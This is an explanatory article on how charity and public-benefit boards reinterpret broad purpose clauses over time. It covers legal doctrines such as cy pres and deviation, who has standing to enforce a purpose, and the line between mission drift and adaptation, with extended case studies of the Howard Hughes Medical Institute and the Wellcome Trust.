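# How boards reinterpret broad public-benefit charters over decades

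## What a purpose clause binds, and who can change its meaning

A purpose clause is the sentence in a charter that states what the organization exists to do. The charter is the legally binding founding document, which may be a will, a trust deed, a constitution, or articles or a certificate of incorporation. English charities call the clause their "objects". Founders often write it broadly because they hope the organization will outlive them and cannot know what its work will involve then. A clause such as "to advance education" settles very little, so the board, meaning the trustees or directors who govern the organization, has to decide what it requires and decide again as conditions change.

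A board reinterprets its charter when it changes what it treats the purpose as requiring, whether or not the wording changes. Medical research funders such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Wellcome Trust have done this, as have universities, the software organization Mozilla and the AI developer OpenAI. Critics tend to call a reinterpretation they dislike a betrayal, while boards tend to call it keeping up with the times. The law settles only some of these disputes because it mostly governs the charter's wording, which many reinterpretations leave unchanged.

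### The layers of a purpose

Under the charter lie several other documents that give the purpose its practical content, and boards can change most of them on their own.

| Layer | What it holds | Who can change it | Whose consent the board needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, with the purpose clause | What the organization exists to do | Trustees or directors, sometimes with members or shareholders | Often a court, attorney general or regulator, depending on legal form and place |
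| Bylaws | Rules for meetings, votes and board seats | Usually the board | Nobody's, unless the charter names someone |
| Mission statement | A public description of the purpose | The board or its managers | Usually nobody's |
| Strategy | Programs and priorities for the next few years | The board, usually on managers' advice | Nobody's |
| Budget | This year's money | The board | Nobody's, except for gifts that carry conditions |

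A board has to ask fewer people about the decisions lower in the table, but those decisions affect the people it serves more directly. For example, a student will notice a cancelled class but will probably never read the charter.

The lower layers can still acquire legal weight. The law professor Evelyn Brody (2004) pointed out in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* that a charity can bind itself through its own fundraising. If it asks for money for a named use, the donations may count as restricted gifts, which it may spend only on that use. Courts do not always hold the charity to its appeal, however. In 1961 a federal appeals court declined to limit the National Foundation to the specific use named in its annual March of Dimes campaign, at least while polio patients in the county concerned were getting adequate care.

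### Trusts, nonprofit corporations and public benefit corporations

How hard it is to change the top layer depends on the legal form the founders chose. In a charitable trust, a donor (the "settlor") hands property to trustees, who must use it for the purpose the settlor wrote down. Under the default American rule, as Katz (2005) summarizes it in *Let Charitable Directors Direct*, trustees must keep pursuing the settlor's specific purpose for as long as they can, unless the trust's terms give them more discretion. If they think the purpose has failed, they have to go to court.

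English trustees have had an easier path since March 7, 2024, when, according to the law firm Willans, trusts gained a statutory power to amend their governing documents. Changing the purposes under that power still requires the consent of the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. A trust deed can remove this requirement by giving trustees their own power of amendment, but under Charity Commission guidance that power must specifically refer to purposes.

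Most American charities are nonprofit corporations, and most of those have boards that choose their own successors. Katz found that a majority of such a board can typically amend the articles of incorporation, presumably including the purpose clause, and can then spend the corporation's general funds on the new purpose. Shareholders must approve a fundamental change to a business corporation's charter, but a charity without voting members has no equivalent group. The corporation must still honor the terms of restricted gifts after it amends its articles.

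States differ a good deal in how much supervision they add. The law published by the Washington State Legislature lets a charitable corporation modify its purposes by amending its articles or bylaws and providing for any gift restrictions, and a court may review the decision only for violations of law. New York is much stricter. *Approvals, notices and effect*, a section of the state's nonprofit law published by the New York State Senate, bars a charitable corporation from filing an amendment that adds, changes or removes a purpose unless the attorney general or a judge has approved it. If the attorney general refuses, the corporation can still ask a judge to approve the amendment.

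England treats companies and trusts more alike. To change its purposes, a charitable company normally needs a 75% vote of its members and then the Charity Commission's consent. The Commission now applies the same test to companies and unincorporated charities. It must consider the charity's original purposes, how closely the new purposes resemble the ones they replace, and the need for purposes that suit present conditions. Reinterpreting a charter involves the same considerations, and Parliament left the Commission to decide how much weight to give each one.

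A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The best-known law of this kind, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires the certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They meet the law's lenient standard if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. At least every two years, the company must report its progress to stockholders against standards the board chooses, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

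A public benefit corporation is otherwise an ordinary company, so its stockholders vote on fundamental changes to its charter. They can therefore block a change to its purpose, but they may also profit from relaxing it. Delaware does at least bar nonprofit corporations without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation, so a charity there cannot become one simply by merging into it.

### What a court can change: cy pres and deviation

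Two old doctrines apply when trustees go to court for relief or corporations want to escape the terms of a restricted gift. One is cy pres (from the law French for "as near"), which lets a court redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one fails. Brody describes a fund whose income was to go each year to the graduating Coast Guard Academy cadet with the best grade in physics and chemistry. The income grew so large that the Academy said it would refuse the gift unless it could use most of the money for science fellowships and visiting scholars. A federal court in Virginia agreed to the change in 1993.

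Deviation is a court's permission to change how a gift is administered while its purpose stays the same. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, gives the hypothetical example of a charitable trust whose trustee may invest only in insured bank accounts and government securities. If that rule is undermining the charity, a court can lift it, and the charity continues the same work with a wider choice of investments.

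Deviation is easier to get than cy pres. Under the version of the Uniform Trust Code published by the Maine Legislature, a court may modify administrative terms once they become impracticable or wasteful or impair the trust's administration. Cy pres requires that the purpose itself fail. The Vermont General Assembly's *Cy pres* statute applies, as modern statutes usually do, when a purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful. "Wasteful" is the recent addition, and the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that restates the law for courts, limited its meaning. In Brody's account, the Institute's commentary does not treat a purpose as wasteful merely because a better use exists. The boundary between the doctrines is unclear because whether a term belongs to the ends or the means of a gift can depend on how a lawyer describes the gift.

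### Three routes to a new meaning

Suppose a founder leaves $100 million "to advance education". For thirty years the board spends $4 million a year on free evening classes for adults who left school early. Then a new board becomes interested in funding other things.

**Amending the words.** The board wants to lend money to its graduates' start-up companies, so it proposes to add "and economic opportunity" to the clause. If the charity is an American trust with no power to amend its purpose, a judge will ask how education has failed as a purpose. It has not, so the trustees will probably lose. If the charity is a nonprofit corporation in Washington State, the directors can make the change themselves. In New York they need approval from the attorney general or a judge, and in England from the members and the Commission. If it is a public benefit corporation, the directors need approval from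 the stockholders. Whoever approves it, an amendment leaves evidence, because anyone can compare the old clause with the new one.

**Reading the same words differently.** The board drops the loans and decides to sell online certificates to office workers instead. It concludes that the certificates advance education because they teach people things. It files nothing, though it may publish a new mission statement.

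Courts sometimes limit how boards can reinterpret a purpose clause, and the limits are hard to predict. In 1961 the Illinois supreme court let a Methodist hospital corporation transfer its Carbondale hospital to another nonprofit, because the corporation's purpose was to run hospitals and nothing tied it to that site. In 1977 a California court ruled that Queen of Angels Hospital could not leave the hospital business and put the money into clinics. Both organizations existed to provide medical care, and both boards thought they were still doing so. The California court looked beyond the written purposes to how the hospital had actually operated, so long practice can narrow a broad clause. Under that approach, thirty years of evening classes might count against our board.

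**Budget changes.** The board can also shift its priorities through the budget, without announcing a new reading of the charter. Each year it cuts another $300,000 from the evening classes and spends the money on certificates. After ten years the classes' budget has fallen from $4 million to $1 million, though no single vote looked like a change of purpose.

Restricted gifts are the main legal obstacle to this, but a determined finance office can get around a carelessly written one by cutting its other funding as the gift comes in. Brody describes an Iowa case in which a donor named Lacy left money to a regional scouting council for the troops of Oskaloosa, the donor's hometown. The council set Oskaloosa's budget as if the gift did not exist, and argued that it had complied because the town received more than the gift brought in. In 2002 the Iowa supreme court rejected the argument and told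 the council to use the money for Oskaloosa's direct benefit or lose it. Without a gift of that kind, our adult students have no restriction to cite.

The routes can also combine. A board may shift its spending first, then adopt a mission statement that describes the new spending, and amend the charter years later, if at all, to bring the paperwork up to date.

### Who can object

In the United States, the state attorney general is the main outside enforcer, meaning a person or body other than the board with power to hold the board to the charity's purpose. The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's site, traces the role to a gap in English trust law. Private trusts have named beneficiaries who can sue a bad trustee, but a charity serves a shifting public, so the common law had the Crown's senior lawyer sue on the public's behalf. State attorneys general can investigate charities of every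 legal form, demand documents and take a board to court. They cannot substitute their own judgment for the board's on matters within its discretion, and a judge decides whether the board exceeded that discretion.

Attorneys general also have other work. Brody quotes a Delaware court's worry that the system depends on "the inclination and budget of a public official". An attorney general is unlikely to prioritize a slow change in a mid-sized charity's budget.

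The Charity Commission is more closely involved with the boards it supervises. It can approve or refuse changes to a charity's purposes, and it can require public notice of changes that need its consent. The Commission or a court can make a scheme, an order that replaces or amends a charity's governing terms. These powers give the Commission strong control over amendments, but a board doesn't need its consent to reinterpret the charity's objects or redirect its money.

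Donors mostly cannot sue to enforce a charitable trust. *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, from the legal casebook publisher CALI, gives the traditional rule that, unless the trust provides otherwise, neither the donor nor the people it benefits can enforce it. They lack standing, meaning that a court will not hear their complaint however good it is. Judges worried that charities would spend their money defending lawsuits from the public.

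That rule has been loosening for donors, at least in some places. The American Law Institute's current restatement of trust law includes settlors among those who may sue. For sixty years, California's courts have heard suits by people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, and in 2005 one let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over an endowed chair in surgery. The clearest recent statement came in January 2026, when a federal court held that Elon Musk could sue as a settlor over his donations to OpenAI, citing a "modern trend in that direction" (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

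The trial that followed left the larger question open. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Time limits are especially hard to apply to charter reinterpretation, since a change that takes ten years has no obvious date from which to count. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, a donors' group complained afterward that donors still do not always have standing to sue. The group has introduced a model bill in several states that would give them standing.

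In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. The evening students could not sue under this rule even if the certificate named them.

### Telling mission drift from adaptation

Mission drift is reinterpretation that serves the organization's income or survival at the expense of its purpose. Adaptation is reinterpretation that serves the same purpose under new conditions. The presence of money does not separate them, since an adaptation can pay for itself. The useful test is a counterfactual: would the board have made this change if it had brought in no money and no extra security? Nobody can observe the answer directly, so one has to look for evidence of it:

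- What had changed in the outside world, before the board acted, that made the old practice serve the purpose less well?
- What happened to the people whom the old practice served?
- Did the new reading ever cost the organization anything, or did it always point toward income?
- Did the board give reasons at the time that someone outside it could check?

The charity's accounts might look identical whether its paid certificates are adaptation or drift. They are adaptation, despite the fees, if a public college has opened nearby with free courses for adults, the charity's evening classes are half empty, and the certificates reach shift workers who can study only at home. They are drift if the evening classes have a waiting list, most certificate buyers already hold degrees, and the fees cover a budget deficit.

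Real cases are rarely so easy to classify. The Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital had been losing patients and revenue for years when its board decided to sell the main building and use the proceeds chiefly for clinics in underserved neighborhoods. In 1999 a New York trial court refused the sale, though the plan could be seen as bringing eye care to people who needed it more. The court warned that a board in financial trouble might find "reprioritization" of its mission an attractive way out, and said this board had made no careful finding that the hospital could not survive. By the test above, the case is closer to drift because the plan began with the finances. But the court never showed that patients would have been worse off, which the definition also requires.

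Katz called the board's side of such disputes a "competing narrative," and it is hard to choose between the two accounts for several reasons. An organization that closes serves nobody, so almost any decision that raises money also serves the purpose indirectly. Only the board knows why it acted. And the parties may be judging the change by different standards, such as the founder's intentions, the current articles, or what the organization has done in practice. Some lawyers argue that directors owe a "duty of obedience" to the original mission. Brody doubted this, arguing that managers would find it legally safer to carry on as before while the organization decayed, and suggested a duty to keep the purpose "current and useful" instead. The same change could breach the first duty and fulfill the second.

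### Why breadth cuts both ways

A narrow clause can go out of date, or the gift can grow unexpectedly large for it. In 1975 Beryl Buck left $10 million in oil stock for the benefit of Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. Ten years later the stock was worth $400 million, and the trustee in charge of distributions asked to spend some of the income across the wider San Francisco Bay area. The attorney general opposed the request and the court refused it, because the county could still put all the income to effective use. A clause such as "to advance education" would not have confined the trustee to one county. It covers evening classes, certificates, scholarships and whatever people learn from in a hundred years, so a board working under it may never need cy pres.

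A broad purpose clause also helps a board that has stopped trying to serve it. Courts can stop a charity from pursuing purposes outside its articles, but the enforcer has to show that the new activity falls outside them. An attorney general who wanted to save our board's evening classes could not win by proving that they did more good than the certificates, because the law leaves that choice to directors. The attorney general would have to prove that a certificate course does not educate. The Buck Trust was limited to Marin County, so its court only had to check where the money would be spent.

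Enforcers therefore look for narrower evidence of purpose, such as a restricted gift, a fundraising letter or a long record of doing one thing. Boards know this too. When Musk sued OpenAI, one of its arguments for ending the case before trial was that he had never identified a specific purpose for his donations. The court let the claim go ahead, but this argument works better when the founding language is broader.

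## A broad purpose with no independent board: the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

Howard Hughes, the aviator, film producer and industrialist, incorporated the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) as a Delaware charity on December 17, 1953. Its charter committed it to "the promotion of human knowledge within the field of the basic sciences", principally medical research and medical education, and to "the effective application thereof for the benefit of mankind". HHMI spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year and about $850 million in 2025, but the purpose clause hardly changed in between, and HHMI still quotes it. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), Chancellor Grover Brown described this as the institute's purpose "at least according to its charter".

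### One trustee and an $18 million debt

The charter gave control of the institute to a single Trustee, who alone could amend the charter or choose a successor. Hughes took the post himself. He then gave the institute all the stock of Hughes Aircraft, a large defense contractor he had just split off from his Hughes Tool Company.

The charter did contain some strict rules, which the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979) reproduces. The institute could not pay profits to the Trustee or lend him money, and if it dissolved, its assets had to go to organizations with the same purposes. These rules all addressed the risk of the institute's money going to Hughes, and none set an amount he had to spend on research or a deadline for spending it.

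Under Hughes, the institute spent very little on research in its first decade. Joel Brinkley reported in *The Richest Foundation* (New York Times, 1986) that it began with an $18 million debt and no direct endowment. Most of what it received from Hughes Aircraft in its first ten years went back, through leases and repayments, to Hughes Tool, which Hughes owned. Research spending came to less than $45,000 in 1954 and less than $5 million in total by the end of 1963. The early records show permission to buy three cars and grants of up to $9,000 a year for twelve fellows.

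Hughes never held anyone, including himself, to account for this. Apart from one minor resolution in 1955, the minute book is blank from 1953 to 1968. A medical advisory board awarded the grants, and its members stopped hearing from him in the mid-1950s. Yet it would have been hard to prove that he had breached the purpose clause, because the clause set no minimum amount and a $9,000 grant to a competent physician does promote human knowledge.

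In 1955 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled that the institute was "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". On March 1, 1957 it reversed itself and recognized the institute as a tax-exempt charity. Less than three months earlier, Hughes had lent $205,000, interest-free, to the brother of Vice President Richard Nixon, and the loan became an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Brinkley found no apparent reason for the reversal, but his only evidence linking it to the loan is the timing. There is also a more ordinary explanation. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, the exemption rested on the fact that Hughes had no financial interest in the institute or its assets. The charter had met that condition from the start, regardless of how little money reached the laboratories.

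### Tax device or charity

Brinkley's article treats the institute as a tax dodge, and its strongest evidence is the timing. In September 1953 the Secretary of the Air Force, Harold Talbott, told Hughes he was making a mess of a great property and gave him ninety days to fix it or lose his defense contracts. Hughes signed the papers on the ninetieth day. Moving the aircraft company into a charity calmed its staff and the Air Force and brought him millions of dollars in tax deductions. He continued to treat the institute as his own. In the late 1960s he tried to make it cover Hughes Tool's losses, and he schemed to move it to Las Vegas if the government would stop testing nuclear weapons nearby.

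Other evidence suggests that Hughes wanted a research institute before he needed one. *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Ellen Wernick's company history on Encyclopedia.com, describes a will he wrote in 1925, a year after inheriting the tool company, that called for an institution to find ways of preventing and treating disease. In 1951, two years before the Air Force's ultimatum, he named six physician-scientists as research fellows and paid them himself. According to the 1984 judgment, he also told close employees that he meant to leave the institute his whole estate. If so, he may have intended the charity to do its main work after his death.

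George Thorn, a Harvard physician who ran the institute part-time, told Brinkley that Hughes "really had no concept of what he wanted" beyond a large building for scientists, with a pool and places to play golf and tennis.

The two readings are compatible. While Hughes lived, the institute worked mainly as a tax and management device, and the debt and the blank minutes are hard to explain otherwise. But his gift of the stock was real and irrevocable. Had he kept the shares, they would have passed to his estate in 1976, and his heirs and the tax authorities would have fought over them along with everything else he owned.

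### The fight over who would be trustee

Hughes's advisers had worried about the succession since 1956. He had delegated day-to-day management to a small executive committee, which adopted bylaws in 1968 without telling him. One sentence let the committee name new trustees if he failed to. When he found out, he called it an "obvious misuse of authority", and he had the bylaws revoked in 1970.

The institute soon needed new bylaws, because the Treasury was about to require charities of its kind to provide for distributing contributions within five years of receiving them. On March 18, 1971, Hughes signed a resolution adopting a draft. On April 5 his lawyer Chester Davis, by then a member of the committee, suggested adding a sentence that gave the committee the Trustee's powers whenever there was no Trustee. In July a copy of the bylaws containing that sentence went into the minute book, attached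 to the March resolution.

Hughes died on April 5, 1976 without naming a successor. What followed took eight years:

1. In 1978 Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, who administered Hughes's estate in the state, asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a new trustee.
2. On July 10, 1978 the committee, relying on Davis's sentence, amended the charter to abolish the office of Trustee and put itself in charge.
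3. In October 1979 the court dismissed Lummis from the case because only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charity's purposes.
4. On January 6, 1984 Chancellor Brown declared the amendment void. The disputed sentence did not exist when Hughes signed the resolution, and Brown concluded that he had never approved it. He also held that a committee Hughes had trusted with management had not inherited control, so the court would have to name the trustees.

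Brown remarked that choosing trustees "certainly represents no bargain for the Court". He decided to appoint several because he thought picking one person would take the wisdom of Solomon. In Brinkley's account, the attorney general chose four, the institute chose four, and those eight chose a ninth. The attorney general's deputy, Bartholomew Dalton, searched published lists of rich and influential people for candidates "not intimidated by large sums of money". The new board included Hanna Gray, the president of the University of Chicago, Irving Shapiro, a former chairman of DuPont, and Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's medical research agency. It also included a Hughes relative and a longtime Hughes employee. The trustees made Fredrickson the institute's first full-time president.

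The court never decided what the purpose clause required. The case was about control of the institute, which meant control of Hughes Aircraft, a company with sales of $4.4 billion in 1982. The attorney general, the only outside enforcer with standing, went to court two years after the founder's death to address the vacancy at the head of the institute, not to challenge thirty years of small grants.

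The lawsuit still led the institute to spend more, from $18 million in 1981 to $39.5 million in 1982 and $56 million in 1983. Brinkley reported that its officers hoped the increase would help sway the judge. The judgment mentions the 1982 figure, but the committee lost. This is an odd case for the test of drift, because a self-interested motive counts as drift only if it harms the institute's purpose, and the committee's effort to hold on to power still sent money to medical research.

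### The sale and the 3.5% rule

In 1985, under pressure from the IRS, the new trustees sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors for about $5.2 billion. HHMI traces its endowment to the sale in its account of its board chairs.

The IRS had been arguing with the institute for more than a decade about what kind of charity it was and how much it had to spend. Tax law set a payout rule, a legal requirement to spend a minimum share of assets each year, for medical research organizations, which carry out research themselves in conjunction with hospitals. The share was 3.5% of the endowment. The two sides disagreed about whether laboratories at universities without a hospital counted, and about how much the institute was worth. The second question had no good answer while its one big asset was a company whose shares nobody traded. The sale supplied a price:

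3.5% × $5.2 billion = $182 million a year

In an interview with *The Scientist* before the dispute ended, Donald Fredrickson, the institute's president, said that it did not want to be a private foundation and would spend at least 3.5% of its endowment each year, probably more. The two sides settled in 1987. According to Wernick, the institute paid the government $35 million and promised to spend $500 million over ten years on top of the 3.5%. The extra spending averages $50 million a year, which brings the annual minimum to about $232 million if the endowment is held at its sale price. The institute's operating budget for 1988 was $230 million.

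Dividing each year's spending by 3.5% gives the largest endowment for which that spending would have met the requirement. The spending figures in the table come from Brinkley and Wernick.

| Year | Spending | Endowment for which this is 3.5% | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | under $45,000 | under $1.3 million | Hughes |
| 1975 | $4 million | $114 million | Hughes |
| 1978 | $15 million | $429 million | Executive committee |
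| 1981 | $18 million | $514 million | Executive committee |
| 1983 | $56 million | $1.6 billion | Executive committee, awaiting judgment |
| 1986 | over $180 million | over $5.1 billion | Court-appointed trustees |

Hughes Aircraft had annual sales of more than $1 billion when Hughes died, so $114 million was almost certainly far below its value in 1975. Even in its best year, 1983, the committee fell about $126 million short of what the 1985 price would have required. The comparison is rough because the company may have gained value between those dates, but no plausible valuation would eliminate the shortfall.

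### Why a percentage worked where the clause had not

To enforce the purpose clause, an attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a particular level of research was too little to count as promoting knowledge. The payout rule replaced that judgment with a calculation that the IRS could make every year, whatever the trustees intended, and the IRS could take away a valuable tax status if they spent too little. The institute's behavior changed quickly. When it was negotiating a joint research center with Yale in 1985, it had to spend $180 million by the end of the year, and by Brinkley's account it was unclear which side was more eager.

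The 3.5% payout rule was only partly responsible for these changes. Spending had already tripled in the two years before the judgment. As a consultant to the old committee, Fredrickson had also replaced appointments through friends and colleagues with proper searches for talented researchers. The rule did not require such searches, and a board could have met it by giving large sums to mediocre laboratories. The new board and the new endowment arrived within two years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the quality of the work. The increase in spending from $56 million to more than $180 million is much easier to attribute to the rule.

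HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) show net assets of $25.6 billion at the start of the fiscal year and $27.6 billion at the end. The institute earned about $3.1 billion on its investments and spent a little over $1 billion, or 4.1% of its opening net assets. Research accounted for $846.5 million of that spending, or about 3.3% of opening net assets. The tax test has its own definitions of endowment and research spending, so these percentages cannot show whether the institute met it. They do suggest that forty years later the institute still spends not far above the legal minimum, while its policy is to fund its programs in perpetuity. The purpose clause gives no more guidance on that choice than it did on Hughes's.

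### The same clause after 1987

The settlement also left the institute free to support work beyond laboratory research, and its trustees chose science education. Gray chaired the committee that wrote the principles for the grants. HHMI says the grants became the largest privately funded education initiative of their kind in the United States. Between 1988 and 1999, one program for undergraduate biology awarded more than $425 million to 224 universities and colleges.

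Medical education had been in the charter's purpose clause since 1953, but grants to improve school science and, later, grants to zoos and aquariums stretched the term considerably. The grants earned the institute nothing and took nothing from its scientists, whose numbers rose from 130 in 1988 to about 330 a decade later. They therefore count as adaptation, though the trustees had already promised the IRS to spend an extra $500 million and had to find uses for it.

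HHMI later changed how it worded its purpose. In the 2025 accounts the purpose is "principally medical research and education", without the earlier "medical" before "education". It now includes the "effective dissemination" of knowledge as well as its application, and "humanity" has replaced "mankind". In the mission statement, which is looser still, HHMI "advances the discovery and sharing of scientific knowledge to benefit us all". These versions fit its free classroom materials and film studio better than the 1953 sentence did, but HHMI was funding such work before it changed the wording. The institute also lists a 2024 certificate of incorporation among its legal documents, so the charter may have been updated to match.

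**Janelia.** For decades the institute had employed scientists, whom it calls investigators, in laboratories at universities and hospitals. In 2001 it announced a $500 million research campus in Virginia, which opened in 2006 as Janelia. According to its accounts, the institute issued $500 million of bonds in 2003 to build the campus and still owes the full amount. Its stated reason was to let biologists work for long periods alongside chemists, physicists and engineers, which university departments and short grants make difficult. Outsiders may find that reason more or less convincing, but it is hard to see the campus as drift from the institute's purpose, since it brought in no income and the university laboratories carried on.

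In August 2024 HHMI announced AI@HHMI, a $500 million, ten-year program to use AI in designing experiments, collecting data and building models in the life sciences. It is based at Janelia and open to the institute's laboratories elsewhere. The program averages about $50 million a year, roughly a twentieth of the institute's 2025 spending. Janelia had by then used machine learning for fifteen years, and its work with Google had contributed to the first detailed map of an adult fruit fly's brain. By January 2026 one project was building AI models to speed up the design of sensors that track processes inside living cells.

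This is the easiest of the new programs to call adaptation. Outside conditions had plainly changed, since AI could do things in biology that it could not do ten years earlier. Research spending also rose in the first year, from $806.6 million to $846.5 million, so the program's money does not appear to have come out of research elsewhere in the institute. A critic who thought the program a poor use of $500 million would find no support in the charter's phrase "the promotion of human knowledge".

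The eight trustees a court appointed in 1984, known as the Charter Trustees, held office for life, and Gray was the last of them to retire. Trustees now serve five-year terms. Life tenure protected the Charter Trustees from pressure, including from each other, but it would also have kept a bad trustee in office for decades. With five-year terms, the board can replace trustees whose judgment has worsened, but it can also decline to renew a colleague who keeps asking why the institute has moved away from its purpose. Gray described the trustees as "the fiduciaries of that mission". No outsider is known to have chosen a trustee since 1984.

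On February 5, 2025, The Wellesley News reported, the institute emailed 104 universities and colleges to end Inclusive Excellence, a $60 million program that helped them keep students from underrepresented groups in science. The grants had three years left to run. In May it paused its Hanna Gray fellowships for early-career scientists, after applicants had submitted their papers. *Is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute Turning Away From DEI for Good* (Udesky, 2025) places these decisions in the context of President Trump's order ending federal diversity programs. A representative of the institute would not comment specifically on whether it had felt pressure, and attributed the decisions to "ongoing uncertainties in the scientific funding environment".

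That reason is hard to reconcile with the institute's finances. It generally accepts no donations, its net assets grew by $2.1 billion that year, and it had $11.5 billion available within twelve months. Its spending on science education, fellowships and media still fell from $109.9 million to $66.1 million. Accounting explains some of that fall, because the institute records a multi-year grant in full when it commits the money, but total grants also fell by almost half, from $54.6 million to $28.9 million.

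Washington was canceling billions of dollars in research grants, and a funder might reasonably have moved money to scientists who were about to lose theirs. The institute did say it would increase support for its current investigators, fellows and scholars. But it gave no figures to confirm this, and the colleges' need for the program had not shrunk. Seth Bush, who worked on the program at California Polytechnic State University, thought the institute had "bent the knee to the new administration". If the aim was to protect the institute from political attack, which Udesky's reporting does not establish, this change comes closer to mission drift than any other since 1987.

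Neither of the safeguards that worked in the 1980s limits how the trustees balance research and education. The payout rule counts medical research, so the institute could close every education program and still comply. An attorney general could invoke the 1953 clause, but its word "principally" leaves that balance to the trustees.

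## Changing a founder's terms through the courts: the Wellcome Trust

The Wellcome Trust is a British charity that funds health research. It began in 1936, when Sir Henry Wellcome, an American-born drug manufacturer, died and left his company to trustees. His written terms covered both the research they should fund and the company that would earn the money. The trustees and their lawyers spent decades asking how far the company terms bound them, and in 1992 a judge released them from most of those that remained. They had much less trouble with the research terms, because a board can reinterpret a broad purpose without asking anyone's permission.

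### What the will required

The Wellcome Foundation was the drug company, and the Wellcome Trust is the charity that owned it. Many of the papers of both are now in Wellcome Collection, the trust's museum and library in London. They include a 24-page typed copy of Henry Wellcome's will, dated 29 February 1932 (Wellcome Collection, *Annotated Will of Sir Henry Solomon Wellcome (Copy)*, 1932). According to a newspaper account quoted in SourceWatch's *Wellcome Trust*, Wellcome left the company's entire share capital to five trustees with instructions on how to spend the income.

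The trust's main instruction was broad. In *The Wellcome Trust at Fifty*, a review of a history of the trust, Warren quotes its "prime object" as "the endowment of medical science". Wellcome also collected on a grand scale, and his trustees had a museum and library to look after. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Governance Wellcome Trust*, still lists an earlier name for the trust, "Will Charities of Sir Henry S Wellcome (the Museum and Library Charity)".

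The will came with a memorandum "for the guidance of his trustees". Such a memorandum ordinarily helps trustees use their discretion but, unlike the will, does not bind them. The limit on selling the company was in the will, so the trustees needed a court's permission to go beyond it.

That limit can be read in two ways. Wellcome may have wanted the trustees to keep the company because it was the best source of income for research, in which case a judge could let them swap the shares for something better under deviation. Or he may have wanted the company to continue for its own sake, as a maker of medicines under owners who cared about medicine. Selling it would then destroy something he meant to protect, however much research the proceeds paid for. The later legal papers mostly treat the company as a source of income, which better suited anyone hoping to sell.

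### Thirty years of legal advice

On 10 December 1956 Mr Justice Upjohn made an order giving the trustees what the printed will calls "Augmented Investment Powers", according to Wellcome Collection's *The Will of the late Sir H S Wellcome*. The trustees could now invest more widely, but they continued to own all of the company.

A few years later the trustees took legal advice on selling the shares themselves. Sir Henry Dale, the Nobel Prize-winning physiologist who had chaired the trustees for two decades, described the advice in a December 1963 paper, "The Grand Design". The barrister Sir Milner Holland had told them that the will did not stop them from offering the public some shares in a subsidiary, Burroughs Wellcome and Co, Overseas. But he thought they would have "no valid reason" even to ask a court for permission to sell any of the parent company, according to Wellcome Collection's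 *The Wellcome Trust*.

Holland advised that the trustees had no good reason to ask a court to allow a sale. He did not say that a court could never allow one, so his advice could change if the trustees' reasons did. The same file holds 1964 instructions to counsel for a proposed case between Lord Piercy, then the trustees' chairman, and the attorney general, whom trustees usually sue when they want a judge to settle a charity's terms. So within months of Dale's paper, the trustees were at least preparing for court.

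In November 1976 the question came up again, this time from the company. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote to A. J. Shepperd, who became the company's chairman the following year, enclosing questions he had raised for counsel. One was whether a court might let the trustees sell shares if wider ownership became in the company's interests, for instance because it needed to raise new capital. This is an awkward argument for a charity because trustees must act for the charity's purpose, and a company's need for capital counts only if a stronger company would pay for more research.

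The trust sold shares in the company in February 1986, still partly to meet the company's needs. It had been the company's sole owner for fifty years, and the company had been its only asset. According to The Independent's *Charity and company move along diverging routes*, the trust sold 21% of the shares to create a market in them, which the company could then use to raise finance.

Other accounts give a different figure. The newspaper passage on SourceWatch, for example, reports that a quarter of the shares went to the public in 1986. Both figures are probably right, with 21% being the stake the trust sold and a quarter being roughly the stake outside shareholders ended up with. Selling 21% would have left the trust with 79%, but by 1992 it held 73.6%. The difference is what one would expect if the company had also issued new shares, at the flotation or afterwards, since this would have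 reduced the trust's percentage without the trust selling any more.

### The 1992 order and the Glaxo takeover

The shares did very well after 1986. By 1992 they made up about 95% of the trust's income-producing assets, and the trustees decided that this concentrated too much risk. They applied to the High Court early that year for a general power to sell. Wellcome Collection's *The Wellcome Trust International Share Offer Dossier* describes 49 volumes of papers on the sale, including four on the court application. The planners also considered the likely effect of that spring's general election.

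The High Court used its special power over charities to modify the will when it approved the application on 30 April 1992. According to The Pharma Letter's *Wellcome sell-off sanctioned* (1992), the trust could cut its stake from 73.6% to 25% by selling up to 417 million shares. That was about two-thirds of its holding. The sale on 27 July raised £2.3 billion, which the trust put into a diversified portfolio.

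The trustees had a strong case for selling because 95% of their assets were in one company, but this problem was not new. In 1963 they had depended on the company at least as heavily, and counsel had seen no valid reason to go to court. Since then, ideas about prudent investing had moved a long way toward spreading risk. The 1986 flotation had also given the shares a market price and ended the trust's sole ownership, so a judge in 1992 was extending a sale rather than starting one, which was easier to justify.

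The court's 25% floor looks like a compromise between the two readings of the will. It let the trustees spread most of the money while keeping the charity's influence over the company its founder had built. Under British company law, changes to a company's constitution need three-quarters of the votes cast, so a holder with a quarter of the shares can usually block them.

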